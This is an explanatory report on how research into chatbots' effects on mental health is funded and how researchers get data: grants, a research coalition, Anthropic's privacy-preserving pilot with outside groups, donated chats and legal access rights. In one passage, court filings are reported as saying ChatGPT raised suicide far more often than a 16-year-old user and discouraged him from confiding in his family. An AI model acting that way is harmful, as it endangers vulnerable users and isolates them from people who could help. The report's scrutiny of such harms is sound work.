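Anthropic's economic research programme offers outside researchers $10,000 to $50,000 each to study how AI affects work and the economy. In December 2025, OpenAI offered up to $2 million in total for independent research on AI and mental health.

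Grants of this size can pay for interviews, data analysis or a small experiment, but large trials cost much more. In the abstinence trial by Zhao and colleagues, the bonuses would have cost about $26,000 if everyone had earned one, which is over half of Anthropic's largest grant before paying any staff. A trial would need about 47,000 participants to detect a doubling in the rate of a breakdown that affects 1 person in 1,000. Paying them only £10 each would cost £470,000, more than twice the limit for an AISI grant.

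Foundations have promised larger sums. In October 2025, ten American foundations, including the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, a plan to spend $500 million over five years. Its priorities are democracy, education, culture, work and security. Researchers could fit a study of chatbots and teenagers under education, but mental health is not a separate priority.

### Comparison with technical AI safety

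The best British comparison is with the Alignment Project, which AISI leads. It funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reports that the first round funded work in eight countries, with grants of between £50,000 and £1 million. The average grant was £450,000, over twice the maximum for a Systemic AI Safety Grant, and the £27 million total was nearly seven times that of the systemic programme's first phase.

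Part of this difference comes from funders other than AISI. OpenAI committed about £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, and Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and other governments' institutes also contributed. AISI also runs its own experiments on people, which it pays for from its main budget. However, most of the systemic grants are for subjects such as telecoms networks and driverless cars, so the funding gap between alignment and psychosocial research is probably wider than the difference between the two totals.

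There is no reliable worldwide figure for spending on either field. Companies do not publish comparable accounts, and any total would depend on whether "AI safety" includes societal harm, which researchers still dispute.

### The AI Psychological Research Coalition

When money is short, researchers can save some of it by sharing questionnaires, software and data. The AI Psychological Research Coalition, an American non-profit, wants to organise this. The psychologist Zak Stein founded it after discussions that began in September 2025. His partners were:

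- Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, and the university's Winston Center on Technology and Brain Development
- the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group co-founded by Tristan Harris
- Fairplay, which campaigns against marketing to children
- the Human Change Foundation.

The group launched in February 2026 as the AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition (Fairplay, 2026) and later dropped "Harms" from its name. It held its first conference, which was by invitation only, in Chapel Hill on 19 and 20 October. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) gives the fullest account of the event. Organisers expected more than 75 academics from 45 universities. In *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health*, Chatterjee (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR that lawyers, parents and advocacy groups also came.

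The participants agreed on seven areas that urgently need research:

- mental illness, including crises and deaths
- thinking and learning
- relationships and attachment
- emotions and identity
- overreliance and dependency, including use that resembles addiction
- how people come to know and believe things
- the development of children and adolescents.

The list makes emotional dependence and mental illness central, unlike AISI's grants or the Anthropic Institute's agenda. The participants also planned to build shared research infrastructure, maintain an up-to-date literature review, and help research teams find funding. The infrastructure would be especially useful if it included the common measures that the field still lacks.

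The coalition is already collecting anonymous accounts from adults who have noticed significant changes in behaviour, mood or relationships, in themselves or someone they know, after long use of AI. Fairplay promises that only academic researchers will use the accounts. As with case reports, researchers may find new questions in them but cannot use them to estimate how common a harm is.

#### Research and advocacy

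Critics could object that the coalition mixes research with campaigning. It describes its literature review as "a joint effort to bridge research and advocacy", and it offers public relations support to both research teams and policy groups. Some of its backers had also settled on policies before the research began. Fairplay and more than 70 other organisations published a model law on chatbots in January 2026, a month before the coalition's launch.

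Dalia Hashad of the Future of Life Institute, a partner in the conference, said at the event, "We are in a public health emergency." The evidence does not yet establish that. Trials have found small average effects on loneliness, and nobody has measured how often chatbots cause severe breakdowns. Hashad added that even the companies do not understand the psychological damage their products can cause. If she is right, that is a strong reason to do more research, but it does not show how much damage there is.

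A campaigning organisation can also influence which true findings get attention. When Prinstein surveyed more than 2,000 middle-school pupils in one American state, about two to four in every classroom said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child. In a class of 25, that is 8% to 16%, so "several children in every class prefer AI" and "the great majority prefer other children" describe the same result. A coalition that uses research to win new laws has a reason to emphasise the first description. The headline of the AI Psychological Research Coalition's *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026) refers to "AI's Psychological Harms", although benefits are also an open question in most of the seven areas.

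It still makes sense to bring campaigners and researchers together, because campaigners know affected families whom a university would struggle to find. Campaigners can also take findings to legislators, whereas the scholars who studied the ethics of the Human Genome Project had no direct way to do so. Vivek Murthy, a former US Surgeon General, told the conference that research and policy had to move together faster than they had on social media.

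People outside the campaign groups have also called for better coordination. According to SmarterArticles, Jake Linardon of Deakin University and 19 co-authors wrote in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in July 2026 that research on AI in mental health care was "fragmented" and its standards inconsistent.

The objection is therefore a reason to check the coalition's methods rather than ignore its results. Preregistration would help, but committing to publish studies that find no harm would matter even more, since an organisation that also runs the publicity may give little help to a researcher with such a result.

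### Anthropic's pilot for outside researchers

Researchers who have funding still need a company's permission to study its conversation logs. In a 2026 trial, Anthropic let three outside groups study its data through Anthropic Insights, the tool formerly called Clio, which shows researchers categories and totals but no conversations. Anthropic (2026) believes this was the first time outsiders ran public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data.

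Each organisation studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. METR is a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. The last column gives the share of conversations in groups that Anthropic altered or removed before handing over the results.

| Research group | Subject | Data | Early result | Altered or removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social and Language Technologies Lab, Stanford | How people work with AI | Claude.ai | Over half of conversations involved delegating work that affects others or is hard to undo | 4.28% |
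| Human Information Processing Lab, Oxford | How people feel while using Claude | Claude.ai | People were more positive when Claude was warm | 3.85% |
| METR | Time saved by coding agents | Claude Code | Newer models seem to save more time | 2.96% |

The researchers wrote questions for Claude to answer about every conversation, such as whether it disagreed with the user. Anthropic's staff helped adapt the questions for the tool, and its lawyers and privacy team approved them. Anthropic then paid for the analysis, ran it on its own computers and checked the results before sharing them. The researchers had about 60 days to analyse the results and send Anthropic a draft.

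Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) lists the grounds on which the company could object under its agreements with the groups: users' privacy, information that could help people break Anthropic's rules, confidential business information and the accuracy of the research. Otherwise the groups could publish whatever they found, including results that embarrassed Anthropic.

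A company that can request corrections for accuracy could use them to dispute a conclusion it dislikes. Anthropic says it requested corrections only to descriptions of how its tool works. It removed descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards, but shared most other evidence of misuse and gave the researchers a reason for each removal. It has published the exact results the researchers received, so other people can check the analysis, but not whether the categories match the original conversations.

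#### Questions that misled

Anthropic's own researchers normally revise their questions over several weeks because wording affects the results. Repeating the privacy review after each revision would have made the outside studies impractical, so the outside groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Because the conversations were public, the groups could compare Claude's answers with the text.

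Some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories when Anthropic applied them to Claude's users. WildChat contains more casual and creative conversations, so tests on it could miss problems that arise in other kinds of conversation. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions.

Questions that assume a problem are especially risky. If researchers ask what Claude did wrong in each conversation and do not allow the answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault in every one. It can also exaggerate small faults. Anthropic warns that Claude may describe agreeing with a user as "uncritical sycophancy" and a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence". Anthropic therefore advises researchers not to use the groups to estimate how common a harm is. They can instead make Claude choose from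 fixed categories that include "not applicable".

These problems matter more in research on wellbeing than on most subjects. Tamkin and colleagues tested how accurately the tool identified the topics of conversations, not users' emotions or Claude's behaviour, so the high accuracy they found does not apply to Oxford's study. As in the disempowerment study, Claude rated both of the things being compared, here its own warmth and the user's mood.

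One remedy would be to ask some users to let researchers read their conversations and check Claude's answers. Unlike WildChat, the sample would contain real uses of Claude, though it would not be typical.

#### Privacy and time

Anthropic asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the results. It gave them the group descriptions, a list of the risks it wanted to prevent, $1,000 of Claude credit and two weeks. They identified nobody, but they linked one group to a popular open-source software project because the group's description repeated some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users in a group.

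This is good evidence that the published results are safe, but weaker evidence about the tool as a whole. The specialists worked from existing results, so they could not test whether planting their own conversations would expose someone else's. Anthropic thinks such an attack is possible but impractical, because the attacker would not know when the company was collecting a sample or what the researchers were asking.

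Protecting privacy also limited what the groups could study. Each study used a new random sample, so nobody could track whether a person grew more dependent from one month to the next. Anthropic says it would have to reconsider its privacy analysis before allowing such tracking.

The pilot was slow and needed a lot of staff time, and Anthropic has not decided how far it can expand the programme. It has invited other researchers to propose studies.

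### Other ways to get data

The Center for Humane Technology argues that researchers need records of the same person over time, citing the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. According to court filings by his family, Adam began using ChatGPT for homework in late 2024 and began confiding in it over the following months. The filings describe ChatGPT mentioning suicide six times as often as he did and discouraging him from talking to his family. No single conversation would show how his use of ChatGPT changed. The centre advised the family's lawyers, so it is not a neutral source on what caused Adam's death, but its argument for keeping such records does not depend on the cause.

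#### Public datasets and donated conversations

WildChat is free, and researchers can read every conversation in it. However, many of the conversations are with obsolete models, and people willing to make their chats public may differ from other users.

Researchers can ask people to donate their own chat histories in confidence. Data protection law in the EU and Britain gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, so this method does not depend on a company's goodwill. Donated histories can cover months or years, and can be combined with questionnaires or, if the donor agrees, medical records. Researchers could then see whether someone's loneliness changed before or after their use of a chatbot increased.

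Donors choose to take part, though, and can delete embarrassing conversations before sharing their data. Conversations may also contain private details about friends or relatives who never agreed to share them. Children, whom the coalition particularly wants to study, would usually need a parent's consent. Prinstein says that pupils in his survey used chatbots for reasons they would not share with parents, so those with the most to hide might well refuse to take part.

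The Center for Humane Technology suggests learning from UK Biobank, which follows the health of half a million volunteers and lets approved researchers from any country use the data. Biobank's volunteers are healthier than the British public, so even a large collection of donated chats would probably not represent all users. Such a collection would be more reliable for studying how individuals change than for estimating how many people a chatbot harms.

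#### Legal rights

Laws can give researchers access to data that neither companies nor users would volunteer. The EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers approved by a national regulator request data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern risks to society, such as serious harm to people's mental wellbeing. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds them.

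Lawmakers wrote the EU's data-access rules for social media and search. They cover a chatbot only if the European Commission designates it, or a service it belongs to, as a very large platform or search engine. A companion app with two million users would be too small, however much harm it did. In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows ministers to make online services provide information to researchers who study online safety, but ministers have to issue regulations first.

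American drug regulators use a system called Sentinel, in which hospitals and insurers keep their patients' records and researchers send in questions and receive only the answers. Anthropic's pilot worked in much the same way. An important difference is that Anthropic both holds the data and makes the product, while the hospitals and insurers in Sentinel do not make the drugs under investigation.

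#### Joint studies and studies without a company

In a joint study, researchers can combine a company's records with surveys and random assignment, as the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI did. This is the strongest design for measuring how a chatbot affects people. It also gives the company the most influence, because its employees help plan the study and write the paper. The Center for Humane Technology says that such partnerships are usually one-off and that researchers need contacts inside a company even to propose one.

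Researchers can run many useful experiments without company data. In written answers to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Prinstein (2025) suggested comparing how adolescents handle a disagreement with a person and with an agreeable chatbot, then measuring how well they solve problems and control their emotions. He also suggested giving chatbots standard descriptions of psychological symptoms and checking their "diagnoses". For AISI's trial of warm and cold chatbots, Kirk and colleagues used Meta's Llama, which anyone can download and alter. Researchers can use such studies to establish causes, but not to find out how many of ChatGPT's users are in trouble.

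### Conflicts of interest

A company that pays for research or supplies the data can influence it without changing the results. It can choose friendly researchers, approve convenient questions, or decline to work again with someone who embarrassed it. Lundh and colleagues' 2017 review for Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, found that drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers reached favourable conclusions more often than other studies. The incentives in AI research are similar, though it may not follow the same pattern.

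Anthropic's pilot protects well against suppression, because the agreements allow the researchers to publish and anyone can download the results. It offers less protection in the selection of researchers, because Anthropic chose groups it already knew and trusted. That is understandable in a trial run but leaves out its harshest critics. Roles also overlap, since Christopher Summerfield, who leads the Oxford lab, is a research director at AISI, which tests Anthropic's models.

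Anthropic says it did not steer the studies towards flattering results, and there is no sign that it did. But none of the three groups set out to measure how often Claude harms people's mental health, and Anthropic can decide whether any of them gets access again. The Center for Humane Technology warns that researchers in this position might hesitate to publish unflattering findings. Readers could not tell from the published record whether this had happened.

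AISI has its own conflict of interest. It partners with Microsoft, and Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all contribute to the Alignment Project. It also relies on companies voluntarily letting it test their models, so publishing a damaging report might make it harder to get access to the next one.

Several things reduce this risk. British taxpayers provide AISI's main budget, and OpenAI's £5.6 million is less than a tenth of one year's allocation. The companies' contributions to the Alignment Project support outside research on alignment, not AISI's experiments on users. AISI has also published results that AI companies would not welcome, including a finding that warmer chatbots increased attachment without improving wellbeing. But AISI could download the model used in that trial, so the trial is weak evidence of how the institute would behave if a company could stop a study by withdrawing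 access.

Companies could reduce the conflict by giving money without choosing who receives it. The Systemic AI Safety Grants come close to this model. Outside reviewers drew up the shortlist, but AISI made the final choice. If several AI companies paid into a fund, an independent panel could select the projects and decide which researchers may query the companies' data. The companies would still have to check the results for privacy, but a researcher who reported that a chatbot was making its users lonelier would not need the chatbot's maker to approve the next study.
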